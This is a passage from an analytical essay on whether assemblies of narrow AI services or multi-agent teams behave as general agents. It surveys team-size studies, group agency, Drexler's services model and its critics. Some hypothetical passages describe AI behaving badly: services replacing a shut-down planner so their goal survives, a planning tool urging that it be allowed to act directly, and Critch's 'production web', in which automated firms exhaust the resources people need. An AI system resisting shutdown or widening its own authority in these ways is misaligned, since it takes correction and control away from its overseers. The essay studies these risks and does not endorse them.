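Doubling a team from three agents to six raises the number of turns from about 24 to 69. The researchers conclude that on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four members. But when they tried teams of up to nine, one of Google's weaker models did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building apps used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight members. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Token use doesn't measure quality, but this result also suggests that the best team size depends on the job.

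### The arithmetic of hand-offs

Suppose a job has twenty steps, and each succeeds 98% of the time if all the earlier steps succeeded. If one failure ruins the job, the job succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Liao and colleagues multiply probabilities the same way in their mathematical model of teams.

A single agent that took the same twenty steps would also succeed 67% of the time, so this figure alone is not an argument against teams. But a team must also pass the work along, and if each of the nineteen hand-offs has a 1% chance of losing something essential, its success rate falls to 55%. Specialists can make up for this by being more reliable at their own steps. In this example, the team would match the single agent if its specialists were 98.9% reliable at each step, and at 99.5% it would succeed about 75% of the time.

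Checking can help much more. Suppose a checker catches 90% of failed steps, never rejects a good one, and sends each failure it catches back for one more attempt that succeeds 98% of the time. Each step then succeeds 99.8% of the time, and without hand-off losses, the job succeeds 95% of the time. But an agent that fails a step once may well fail it again for the same reason. If the second attempt works only half the time, the job's success rate falls to 80%. The checker also has to recognise a bad result, which is difficult for a narrow system when the work is outside its field.

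Hand-offs cost computation as well. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) gives the approximate cost of a chain with L hand-offs as

(L + 1)x + 2mL,

where x is the number of tokens each agent spends on its own work and m is the length of each message. The message counts twice because one agent writes it and another reads it. With twenty agents and messages of 500 tokens, communication costs 19,000 tokens. If the total budget is 20,000, each agent has 50 tokens left for its work. Shorter messages would leave more, but they would also be more likely to omit something that the next agent needs.

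### Giving one agent the same budget

Anthropic described large gains from a multi-agent research system in 2025. According to Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Anthropic attributed much of the advantage to extra computation. Kim and colleagues tried to control for this by matching average budgets at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but their centralised teams still took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for the single agent. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the study by Kim and colleagues doesn't describe a token limit enforced while each task ran.

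Tran and Kiela set such a limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested a single agent and five kinds of team on questions that require several facts, such as those in FRAMES. The table shows the averages over four models and two sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent (%) | Best kind of team (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 |
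| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.3 |

The teams did better only with a budget of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. With larger budgets, the single agent was slightly ahead or about level. The comparison may have favoured the teams, because Google's Gemini models tended to stop well short of their limit when working alone. In one analysis, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much reasoning when it worked as a team. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% when two copies debated, against 41.9% for a single copy with 5,000 tokens. But a single copy prompted to analyse the question more thoroughly scored 45.5%.

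Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a team write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer, but it can't add any. An ideal reader with all of C will therefore do at least as well as one with only the messages.

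The theorem assumes an ideal reader, and real models aren't ideal. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the text with random words, the single agent still did better, but the team did better when they replaced 70%. Breaking the problem into steps seems to have helped the team ignore misleading material. The theorem also assumes that the messages contain only what the team drew from C. But a specialist might add knowledge from its own training, or a measurement that no other agent can make. The inequality doesn't apply to a team with such specialists, and the manufacturer's services would be an example.

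A team that does worse than a single agent on average can still solve problems that the agent gets wrong. In one comparison of 1,175 questions, the single agent answered 389 correctly and the team 337, but 72 of the team's correct answers were to questions the single agent had missed. Choosing the correct answer whenever either of them had it would have given a score of 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent, but as with routers, the difficulty is in making that choice.

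Yang and Shi tested teams on customer service, using τ²-Bench and about 7,950 simulated conversations. Each team had one agent that planned and talked to the customer, another that used the company's database and a third that advised on policy. The limit on the team's writing was generous, since three quarters of the single agent's conversations used no more than a quarter of it. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and industry that met the basic checks, and about equally well in the other. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 points. In two of the combinations, the single agent scored clearly below 45%, so Kim and colleagues' rule predicted a gain, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and it wrote 5.5 times as much.

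A flaw in the team's design explains part of these losses. The planning agent couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out exactly as written only a quarter of the planning agent's orders to change records. Some orders named tools that didn't exist. A later fix raised the share to 72% in a very small test, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the full experiment, so their result is weak evidence against well-designed teams. It does illustrate that the controller of any group of specialized systems needs accurate information about what each one will accept.

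Yang and Shi also identify a statistical trap in testing the 45% rule. If a single agent gets lucky and scores too high, the team's gain will look too small. A graph of gains against single-agent scores will therefore slope downwards even if teams help strong and weak models equally. The measured slope tends towards

λβ − (1 − λ),

where β is the true slope and λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability. If β is zero and λ is 0.9, the measured slope is −0.1. Yang and Shi avoided this by rating each model on the two industries they weren't currently comparing. Their estimate was −0.41, but with a 95% confidence interval from −1.51 to 0.68, so they couldn't tell whether stronger models gain less from teamwork.

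In these tests, teams lose most of their advantage when the single agent has a comparable budget. The financial tasks are the main exception, and it would be useful to know whether teams still do better on them under a strict budget limit for every task.

### A theory that favours teams

Liao and colleagues argue that systems of specialised agents are a more promising route to AGI than ever larger single models. One of their reasons is what they call the "Average Trap". A single model has one set of parameters, but the best parameters for law may differ from the best for chemistry, so training produces a compromise that is ideal for neither. They extend their argument about routers to teams in which agents pass work along a network, and claim that the team's errors shrink much faster than a single model's as training data increases.

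The claim about compromise depends on the model's size. A small network may have to give up some ability in chemistry to learn law, but a large one can use different parts of the network for each. Liao and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper that the single model is big enough to fit all its training data, so it may not have to compromise on that data at all.

The experiments with teams don't test the claim about training data, because the researchers used models that were already trained. They do contradict the broader suggestion that dividing work among agents generally improves results. Liao and colleagues reply that current teams fail because people design them badly. This is partly right, since Kim and colleagues found that the same models performed very differently depending on how they were organised, and Yang and Shi's AI team had an obvious defect. Liao and colleagues also recommend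 adding critics or judges after long chains of work, which is consistent with the arithmetic of checking.

But their theorem is little help in telling a good design from a bad one. It requires only that the topology factor, which adds up how sensitive the final result is to each agent's errors, be finite. Almost any real team would meet that condition, including the teams that did badly in Minecraft. The theorem implies that such a team will eventually win with enough data, but doesn't specify how much. Unless its supporters can use the theory to identify a well-designed team before anyone tests it, they can explain away every failure as bad design.

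### Teams of general models

The main limitation of this evidence is that nearly all the teams consisted of general language models, which remain general even when given a specialist's role. The experiments therefore measure how well general systems coordinate, and provide little evidence about whether narrow systems can become general by working together.

Kim and colleagues came slightly closer by mixing strong and weak models on the web research tasks. With models from each of the three companies tested, centralised teams did better with strong workers and a weak controller than with weak workers and a strong controller. With Anthropic's models, a weak controller and strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% for an all-strong team. This offers some support for the worry about a weak controller in charge of superhuman specialists. With OpenAI's and Google's models, however, mixed centralised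 teams did worse than all-strong teams. The weak controllers were all general models, as were the controllers in HuggingGPT and in most of the later systems with trained controllers.

A team of narrow systems would easily outperform its best member, since none of the manufacturer's twelve services could run the company alone. It would be more informative to compare the team with a general model on the same budget, using jobs that none of the twelve services was built for, but none of these experiments does so.

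## When a collection of systems counts as one agent

An assembly of systems could have general capability without being an agent, just as a library covers a huge range of subjects without pursuing a goal. Removing a dangerous book from a library solves the problem, but removing a dangerous component from an assembly that pursues a goal may not, because the other components may adjust to the loss.

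### Beliefs and goals of a group

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised collections, such as firms, courts and states, are agents in their own right, or "group agents". They derive this from a general account of agency, which List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates as three conditions:

- The entity has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
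- It has states that represent how things should be, which serve as its goals.
- It can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs.

According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit consider these conditions necessary and jointly sufficient. None of them requires a brain, and List describes group agents as a kind of AI that runs on people instead of electronics. Pettit (2023) has since added elements that fit people better than software, such as members acquiescing and authorising a voice for the group.

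List argues that some collections are literally agents because social scientists can't explain their behaviour otherwise. Economists, for example, predict a firm's behaviour by treating it as seeking profit. Ascribing a goal to the pedestrians who happen to be on a street doesn't help explain what they do. When workers strike together, List regards the individual workers as the agents, since cooperation alone doesn't make a group an agent.

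A group's beliefs can also differ from its members' beliefs. Suppose the manufacturer asks three AI services to vote on a new bracket. P is "the bracket is strong enough" and Q is "the alloy will arrive on time". The manufacturer should launch the bracket only if both are true.

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Service 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Service 3 | No | Yes | No |
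| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each service is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The company could vote on P and Q separately and derive the conclusion, but then it launches the bracket although two of the three services advise against it. Or it could vote only on the conclusion and cancel the launch, but then it has to give up P or Q, even though a majority accepts each. With three premises, the company can derive a conclusion that all three services reject, because if each service rejects a different premise, every premise still wins by two votes to one.

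List and Pettit proved in 2002 that majority voting shares this problem with every rule that counts all members equally and settles each proposition in the same way, using only the members' views on that proposition. For some combinations of views, any such rule gives inconsistent or incomplete answers. A regulator who read every component's output would therefore also need to know how the assembly combined those outputs to predict what it would do.

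The dilemma doesn't show that any particular collection is an agent, since three strangers could hold the same views as the three services. A group agent also needs a procedure that removes the contradiction and a way to act on the result. In a human group, a member who opposes the launch may vote against P dishonestly. Narrow services with fixed jobs are unlikely to do that, so treating a group as one agent might predict behaviour better for an assembly of these services than for a human committee.

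### Why services need not add up to an agent

Drexler argues that a system made of rational agents need not itself act as a rational agent, contrary to a common assumption in discussions of AI risk. The assumption draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that if an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, it acts as though it gave every outcome a number, its utility, and chose whatever had the highest expected utility. Drexler points out that these conditions are easy to satisfy. A system that acts only once can't be inconsistent, and a translation service can be rational in this sense without pursuing anything beyond the translation.

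He then argues that there is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents. Suppose the manufacturer has to choose between two brackets. The design service gives bracket A a utility of 10 and bracket B a utility of 4, while the purchasing service gives them 1 and 3. The totals are 11 and 7, so A wins. The units of utility are arbitrary, though, so multiplying the purchasing service's numbers by ten wouldn't change any of its choices. But it would change the totals to 20 and 34, and B would win. Using rankings instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets five plausible requirements.

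So a group doesn't automatically have a goal, but someone can give it one. The manufacturer could convert everything into dollars, as firms do, and tell each service what a gram of weight or a day's delay is worth.

Drexler also notes that a client may want services to oppose each other, for example by having one propose a plan and another criticise it. Rational agents that interact can reach an outcome that is worse for all of them, which a single agent with their combined goals would avoid. If the services are fixed functions, they can't negotiate or adapt to each other's purposes, so they can't collude in the way people might. This last point is weaker for services built on language models, which can negotiate in plain English.

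However, internal opposition does not rule out agency. List argues that members of a group agent can disagree deeply, and even struggle for power, as long as an observer still needs the group's goals to explain what it does. A company can still seek profit even if its auditors constantly fight its sales department. Its agency depends on whether the dispute ends in a decision that the whole company carries out.

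Drexler's most basic objection is that a client can choose which member of a group to address. If one service recommends an expensive alloy, the client can ask a competing service. Treating the two as one entity would wrongly assume that the client can't consult them separately. This is a good reason not to call an open pool of services an agent, but it depends on who controls access. If the manufacturer's services accept orders only from a planner, outsiders can't choose among them or compare their answers.

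Drexler concedes that combinations of services could implement a single general agent, and that dangerous agent-like behaviour might emerge without anyone intending it, just as evolution produced powerful agents from simpler ones. He expects harmful interactions between services to be routine and says there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents". His argument therefore shows that an assembly need not be an agent, but does not settle which assemblies are. He wants researchers to study that question, and considers systems that people deliberately build to pursue open-ended goals, such as making money, a particularly difficult problem.

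### Processes that continue without anyone's intention

An assembly might also be hard to stop even if it isn't an agent. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to continue regardless of who carries out each step, such as a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still ends up at the same place. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to persuade one person to stay behind.

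His main example is a fictional "production web". Companies adopt AI that automates management, and those that hold back lose business. Automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing trade increasingly with each other, until they no longer need people as workers or customers. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so governments find it hard to show that anyone has done harm. Eventually the companies use up farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive. Two other versions of the story end the same way. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In the other, banks automate themselves to keep up, whereas in the original the companies abandon banks for digital currencies.

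Critch attributes this to competitive pressure, which acts as a control loop by rewarding faster production and eliminating slower producers. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, says that market structure, including monopolies, unions and regulation, explains such outcomes better than individual firms' choices do. Making one company's AI safe may therefore achieve little if a competitor takes that company's place. Critch recommends both reducing the competitive pressure and giving each system strong preferences against harming people.

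The stories are illustrations, not evidence that this will happen. Competition partly explains why an AI that faithfully served its shareholders would use up the oxygen they breathe, since a company that held back alone would lose business without saving much oxygen. But Critch also gives the companies opaque objectives that differ from what people want, and these contribute to the disaster too.

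Critch prefers not to call these processes agents. For readers who want to, he suggests an informal definition in which an agent is a process that extends across several agents and tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. A regulator should worry about a process that meets this definition, but the process need not have beliefs or goals. For example, a traffic jam can persist while every car in it changes, even though nothing in it is trying to keep the road blocked.

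### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a firm from a traffic jam by defining an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change the price if customers became more sensitive to it. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

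Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

while choosing left gives it a chance of 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse ends up on its chosen side only 25% of the time. The two probabilities swap, and left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns about the new ice and switches to left passes the test.

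Another experiment identifies the goal. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice, which would show that it cared about position only as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm that looks for decisions and goals and assigns connected ones to the same agent.

To apply the test to the manufacturer, suppose customers stop caring whether a bracket arrives in two days or ten. A delivery service that was trained to minimise delivery times and then frozen will keep paying for fast routes. The pricing service may change its prices as sales figures come in, but no component will adjust the trade-off between speed and cost. If the manufacturer adds a planner that seeks profit and can learn about the change, the planner will order slower, cheaper deliveries. The assembly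 as a whole then adapts, even though the delivery service still doesn't optimise for profit.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where the tester draws its boundary. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools a room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder, so the thermostat alone fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Many trained AI systems are similar. A delivery service whose AI no longer learns isn't an agent by this test, but the service together with an engineering team that regularly retrains it may be.

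The number of agents in a system can also depend on how detailed the model of it is. Kenton and colleagues consider a learning system with an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model contains two agents, because the actor uses the critic's estimates to choose actions while the critic tries to make those estimates accurate. A coarser model contains one agent, which seeks reward. Both models are correct, but the coarser one is probably more useful to a regulator who wants to know how the system will affect the world.

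The algorithm also wrongly merges a person and a robot into a single agent when they share a goal. It could likewise merge twelve separate services that all aim at the firm's profit, or merge those services with a human engineer who wants the firm to succeed. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the algorithm can find an agent in one causal model but not in another that is essentially the same. The paper proposes measuring goal-directedness on a continuous scale instead, which would suit an assembly that became more like an agent as its owner connected its parts more closely.

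### From thermostats to a planner

The table applies these ideas to four collections. Each thermostat controls one room of a building, and the planner directs the manufacturer's twelve services with a standing instruction to increase profit.

| Collection | Goal of the whole | Shared memory | Response when one part fails | Adapts as a whole? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat network | None | None | Neighbours react only if their own rooms get colder | No |
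| Firm | Profit, or whatever its board sets | Accounts and files | Managers repair or replace it | Yes |
| Market | None | Prices, in a limited sense | Others fill the gap if it pays them | Only where the participants' own returns change |
| Services with a planner | The standing instruction | The planner's records | The planner reassigns the work | Yes, if the planner can detect the change |

Each thermostat arguably meets List's conditions in a very simple way, since its temperature reading serves as a belief and its setting as a goal. The network doesn't meet them, because nothing in it represents the building's temperature or sets a single target for the whole building. If one thermostat is set to 18°C and its neighbour to 24°C, one may run the cooling while the other runs the heating. A central program that tracked the energy bill, adjusted all the settings and learned from the results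 would make the network much more like an agent, but the network would still only heat and cool a building.

The market is the most difficult case because its rationing of a scarce alloy through prices can look like the work of an agent. A tester could check by changing something that affects the total benefit but doesn't matter to the traders, such as making a factory's waste more poisonous to people downstream. An agent that sought the greatest total benefit would respond, but the market won't, because prices leave out harm to outsiders unless someone charges for it.

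The planner makes the services more like a firm, partly because its goal persists. A planner told to increase profit always has a reason to acquire more money, suppliers or services, whereas one told to bring out a cheaper bracket by spring is finished once the bracket is on sale. Aguirre's scheme would put both planners in the same tier if their other properties matched.

The planner also needs a memory that connects its decisions over time. If it started each morning without one, it could not check whether last month's price cut had worked, and it might reverse its own plans without detecting the change. The memory could be a database outside the planner that all the services can read, so a tester who examined only the planner could miss it.

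Finally, the planner corrects deviations. If the delivery service fails, the planner finds another one, and if the design service keeps specifying an alloy that nobody can deliver, the planner overrules it. Competitors in a market also fill gaps, which is why Critch's processes are so persistent, but each competitor does so only when it benefits. The planner can order a component to lower its own score, for example by delivering more slowly, to serve the goal of the whole system.

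In this arrangement, a regulator could reasonably call the planner the agent and the services its tools. Shutting down the planner would leave twelve services that no longer shared a goal. But suppose the goal and the records are in a shared database, and any service that detects falling profits can order a replacement for whatever has failed, including the planner. Shutting down the planner would then achieve little, because the services would soon replace it with another that pursued the same goal. The goal would belong to the system as a whole rather than to any one component, and to stop it a regulator would have to delete the goal from the database or disconnect the services from each other.

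Responsibility is also harder to assign with an agent of this kind. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks the law should have held the company itself responsible, for example by targeting its assets or its permission to operate. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can act as a moral agent or if someone else has accepted liability in advance. The manufacturer could accept liability for its own twelve services. If the services and the database belonged to a dozen firms in different countries, each firm could say it had supplied only one part.

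## Would services stay separate? The dispute over comprehensive AI services

Assemblies of narrow services are a problem for regulators only if developers keep the services separate. If developers merged them into one general agent, a two-property rule would easily cover it. Drexler predicted in 2019 that developers would have little reason to merge them. His critics replied with three claims that are easy to confuse: integrated agents will perform better than services, they will be cheaper to build, and people will build them anyway. Any one could be true without the others. For example, researchers might build a general agent out of curiosity even if services were better and cheaper for every practical job.

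### Drexler's case for separation

Drexler starts from what people want AI to do, such as drive a car, design a spacecraft or prove a theorem. No single job needs every ability AI might have, so a customer gains nothing if the system that designs the spacecraft can also drive the car. He also argues that developers wouldn't need a general agent to improve AI. An agent that could improve itself would first have to be good at developing AI systems, and a developer could use that skill directly to make more services.

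He also thinks that optimisation keeps services focused. Suppose developers train the manufacturer's design service to produce better brackets with less computation. Training tends to eliminate any computation the service spends on the company's finances, because it doesn't improve the brackets. Separate parts are also easier to reuse and check. Engineers can put a well-tested vision component into a new product, and a client can have one service look for faults in another's work.

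Finally, Drexler expects people to keep control of strategic decisions. He accepts that speed matters in missile guidance and financial trading, which favours handing control to AI. In strategy, he argues, quality matters more than speed, and goals are often ambiguous. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, so leaders can use its ability without giving up their authority. A strategy that people choose slowly can still allow for fast action. American planners, for instance, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, but it includes immediate counterstrikes.

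All these arguments concern incentives. Drexler accepts that general agents are possible and largely agrees that people will build them anyway. He writes that so many people want AGI that someone will probably build it "unless actively prevented". He hopes that powerful services will exist first and help to contain such agents.

### Whether integrated agents perform better

Richard Ngo (2019) argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts. To write his critique, he had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on wide background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

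Drexler can reply that one service could both understand an unfamiliar theory and criticise it, since his services may know a great deal about the world outside their tasks, as a good translation service must. But a system that can do this is close to general, so even if it is still called a service, it lacks the narrowness that a regulator cares about. Ngo describes the problem as a trade-off, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

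Ngo also points to the success of end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on its final results instead of training each part for its own step. Suppose the manufacturer trained its design and purchasing services together and rewarded them only for good brackets that arrived on time. They might develop an efficient code for exchanging information about strength, thickness and delivery dates, which would settle the conflict over the alloy. But engineers might be unable to read the code, and the parts would no longer have separate tasks to test. Ngo remarks that a definition of services broad enough to include such parts would also include the lobes of the human brain.

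Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, published a summary of Drexler's report in January 2019. It drew 77 comments, according to *AI Services (CAIS)*, an index of the debate, and the discussion produced a more careful version of the argument for end-to-end training. When data and computing power are limited, separate parts usually work better because engineers supply the structure. With enough data and computing power, a single system learns a better structure, at least for tasks like those it trained on. Developers might then use separate parts for the tasks that are hardest at the time and replace them with integrated systems a few years later.

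Drexler argues that broad ability involves too many different tasks for anyone to train it end to end. Skill in organic chemistry contributes little to skill in ancient Greek, so he would expect little benefit from training them together. Language models are strong evidence against this, because training on one simple task, predicting the next word, gave a single system useful abilities in both.

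Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a similar-sounding argument, but about action instead of breadth. It contrasts tool AIs, which give people information to act on, with agent AIs, which act by themselves. An agent that only answers questions is a tool, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Being able to act also helps a system learn, because it can choose its own data and concentrate on the examples that will teach it most. Similarly, researchers who check a trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the planned sample.

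Gwern's comparison assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. Even if it does, the comparison gives no reason to merge different services. A delivery service that booked its own lorries and chose its own training data would be an agent in Gwern's sense, but it would still only deliver goods. Drexler's model allows such agents as long as their tasks are bounded. Under a two-property rule, Gwern's argument matters most for systems that are general and expert but leave the action to people, because removing the people would add the missing property, autonomy.

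### Whether integrated agents are cheaper to build

People use mostly the same mental faculties for very different jobs. Ngo concludes that if many services need similar faculties, combining those services in one system will be more efficient, especially if that system can take on new tasks without retraining. Drexler proposes letting separate services share components instead. He also argues that a general agent would need all the same functions as the services, so combining them in one system would only hide the complexity.

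Foundation models greatly weakened this reply. These are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Suppose there are n tasks, and training a separate system for each costs C. A foundation model costs F to train and c to adapt to each task. The total costs are then

nC for separate systems, and F + nc for adapted ones.

Suppose each separate system costs $10 million to build (C), a shared model costs $1 billion (F), and adapting that model to each task costs $100,000 (c). Separate systems are then cheaper for up to 101 tasks. For 1,000 tasks, they cost $10 billion, compared with $1.1 billion for the adapted ones. These figures are invented, but adapting a model can cost even less. In the experiment by Rank and colleagues, it cost about $35 for an agent to teach a small model to write code.

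Matthew Barnett criticised Drexler's report in June 2023 for neglecting foundation models, and Drexler published a reassessment a month later, as *AI Services (CAIS)* records. Drexler had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but he accepted that language models significantly, though not decisively, weaken his argument about complexity, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He maintained, however, that his abstract model still fits, because developers use further training and instructions to give general models bounded roles, such as translating or answering medical questions.

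That describes many products well, but it is a weaker claim than the one it replaces. Ngo had already complained that "service" was a fuzzy term, and if it includes any general model assigned a specific job, almost every commercial AI product supports Drexler's model. The difference is crucial for a two-property rule because a customer-service agent based on a general model may do one job for its owner, but somebody could give it a very different one by changing its instructions.

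The cost of running foundation models remains one strong reason to specialise. If a general model costs ten cents per task and a small specialised model costs one cent, a company with ten million tasks a year saves $900,000 by using the small one. Cost therefore often favours specialised systems in use, even though it favours general ones during development.

### Whether people will build agents anyway

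Gwern's economic argument is that people slow AI down. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time it takes to make a trading decision, a faster program can at most double the speed of the whole process. More generally, if people account for a share h of the time, improving everything else can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/h. This is a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering.

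For strategic decisions, the same arithmetic supports Drexler. If directors spend two days choosing a plan that the company then follows for a year, removing the directors saves only about half a per cent of the time.

But people can also make decisions worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move. The players were choosing among excellent options, as Drexler recommends, but their choices still made the results worse.

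But chess has one clear goal, while Drexler is thinking of decisions with several goals that people may weigh differently. A program can't make a better choice between safety and growth until somebody has decided how much each matters. A company that cares only about profit is closer to chess. Ngo expects that when a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, there will be no reason to keep them. The company's separate AIs may then become one system with an unbounded goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. In his report, Drexler expects leaders to keep their authority unless more powerful people remove them. This is a large exception for companies, because shareholders can remove a chief executive.

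Drexler's readers have also asked whether an AI could do the most difficult jobs without being an agent. In his *Book Review* of the report, Scott Alexander (2019) gives the example of planning a defence against nuclear attack, which has few precedents to learn from and so seems to need common sense. Drexler answers that a system with common sense could still be a service. Alexander wonders whether training in simulated worlds, which might give an AI common sense, would also give it drives of its own, as evolution did for humans.

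Language models have partly answered Alexander's question in Drexler's favour, since they gained broad knowledge by predicting text, without a simulated world. But people with goals wrote that text, and Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate agents after training only on prediction. Alexander also argues that if services are less effective than agents, there will eventually be pressure to build agents. He admits he doesn't understand why Drexler disagrees.

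A planning tool's advice could add to this pressure. As *Tools want to become agents* points out, a tool that looks for the best use of its owner's resources is itself one of those resources. The manufacturer's planner might therefore recommend that the company let it place orders directly. Even if the manufacturer refused, a competitor might agree. The discussion of Shah's summary raised the even simpler possibility of connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out. Keeping the two separate lets someone read each plan first, though an owner in a hurry could skip that step.

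### What developers have built

By 2026, it was clear that most developers would not train a separate system for each task. The most capable systems are general models, and developers build most agents on them. In January, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) nevertheless credited Drexler in *Import AI 441* with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as many interacting services and not as one inscrutable agent. This is a fair description of how people use AI, but many of those services are the same few general models in different roles.

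Specialised models still have a market. According to jdinkla, a personal website, Microsoft launched seven models of its own in June 2026, including a reasoning model and MAI-Code-1, a coding model tuned for GitHub and built into Microsoft's programming tools. So even a company that can train a reasoning model found it worthwhile to offer a separate one for code. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general model, with safety classifiers, narrow systems that screen for dangerous content. This resembles Drexler's idea of using some services to check others, except that the system being checked is general.

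General models also call narrow tools, though often not for the hardest part of the work. NVIDIA's Orchestrator, for example, mostly called other general models and rarely called the dedicated mathematics and coding models. Orchestrator is itself a small specialised model that saves money, although it too began as a general language model.

The research firm Gartner projects that 40% of business applications will contain task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5% in 2025, according to Shimabukuro (2026). Gartner also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of unclear value or inadequate risk controls. The first forecast gives only limited support to Drexler, because "task-specific" describes an agent's job, not the range of tasks that the model behind it can do.

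His claim that general agents offer "no compelling value" has held up less well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies are making their models more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. The page accompanies a book that warns against superintelligence, but the companies' products support it on this point.

Drexler's recent work focuses more on what people should do. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that structured workflows can direct superintelligent capabilities without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. He may well be right, but companies might still not choose to work this way. A commentary on his recent articles, *how and why to read drexler on ai*, lists when people might still want agents as one of the questions he leaves underexplored.

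### If the law keeps services separate

Under a two-property rule, companies might keep services separate even if integrated agents performed better. Suppose a general agent would earn a company $10 million a year more than separate services, but would add $15 million in licensing, insurance and expected liability. The company would choose the services, but would have good reason to connect them more closely to recover as much of the $10 million as it could. For example, it could give them a shared memory, add a weak controller or train them together, until they worked almost like a single agent.

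The law could also rule out the cheapest way of making services, which is to adapt them from a general model. A design service made this way may still be able to write contracts or computer code, so it probably lacks the fixed scope that Aguirre's safe harbour for narrow systems requires. A regulator could accept a filter that blocks other requests, but somebody might remove it. If the regulator instead required developers to train every service separately, the cost of 1,000 services in the earlier example would rise from $1.1 billion to $10 billion.

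Drexler lists methods that might offer a compromise, such as limiting what a system learns or using distillation to limit how much it can retain. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one, and can do so for a single task. But if the large model is general, the regulator has to permit a general model somewhere, perhaps on condition that it isn't autonomous.

Keeping services separate would also require international coordination. Ngo thinks integrated agents would eventually overtake systems of services, and he doubts that countries could coordinate well enough to stop people from building such agents. Gwern accepts that regulation may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. In Ngo's account, Drexler is more hopeful because AI services could make coordination and surveillance easier if governments had the political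 will.

If such a rule did hold, experience so far would be a poor guide to what assemblies of narrow systems can do, because developers have had little reason to build them for general capability. A rule that made general agents expensive would give developers a reason, and the resulting assemblies could be far more capable than any that exist today.

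## Failures that spread between narrow systems

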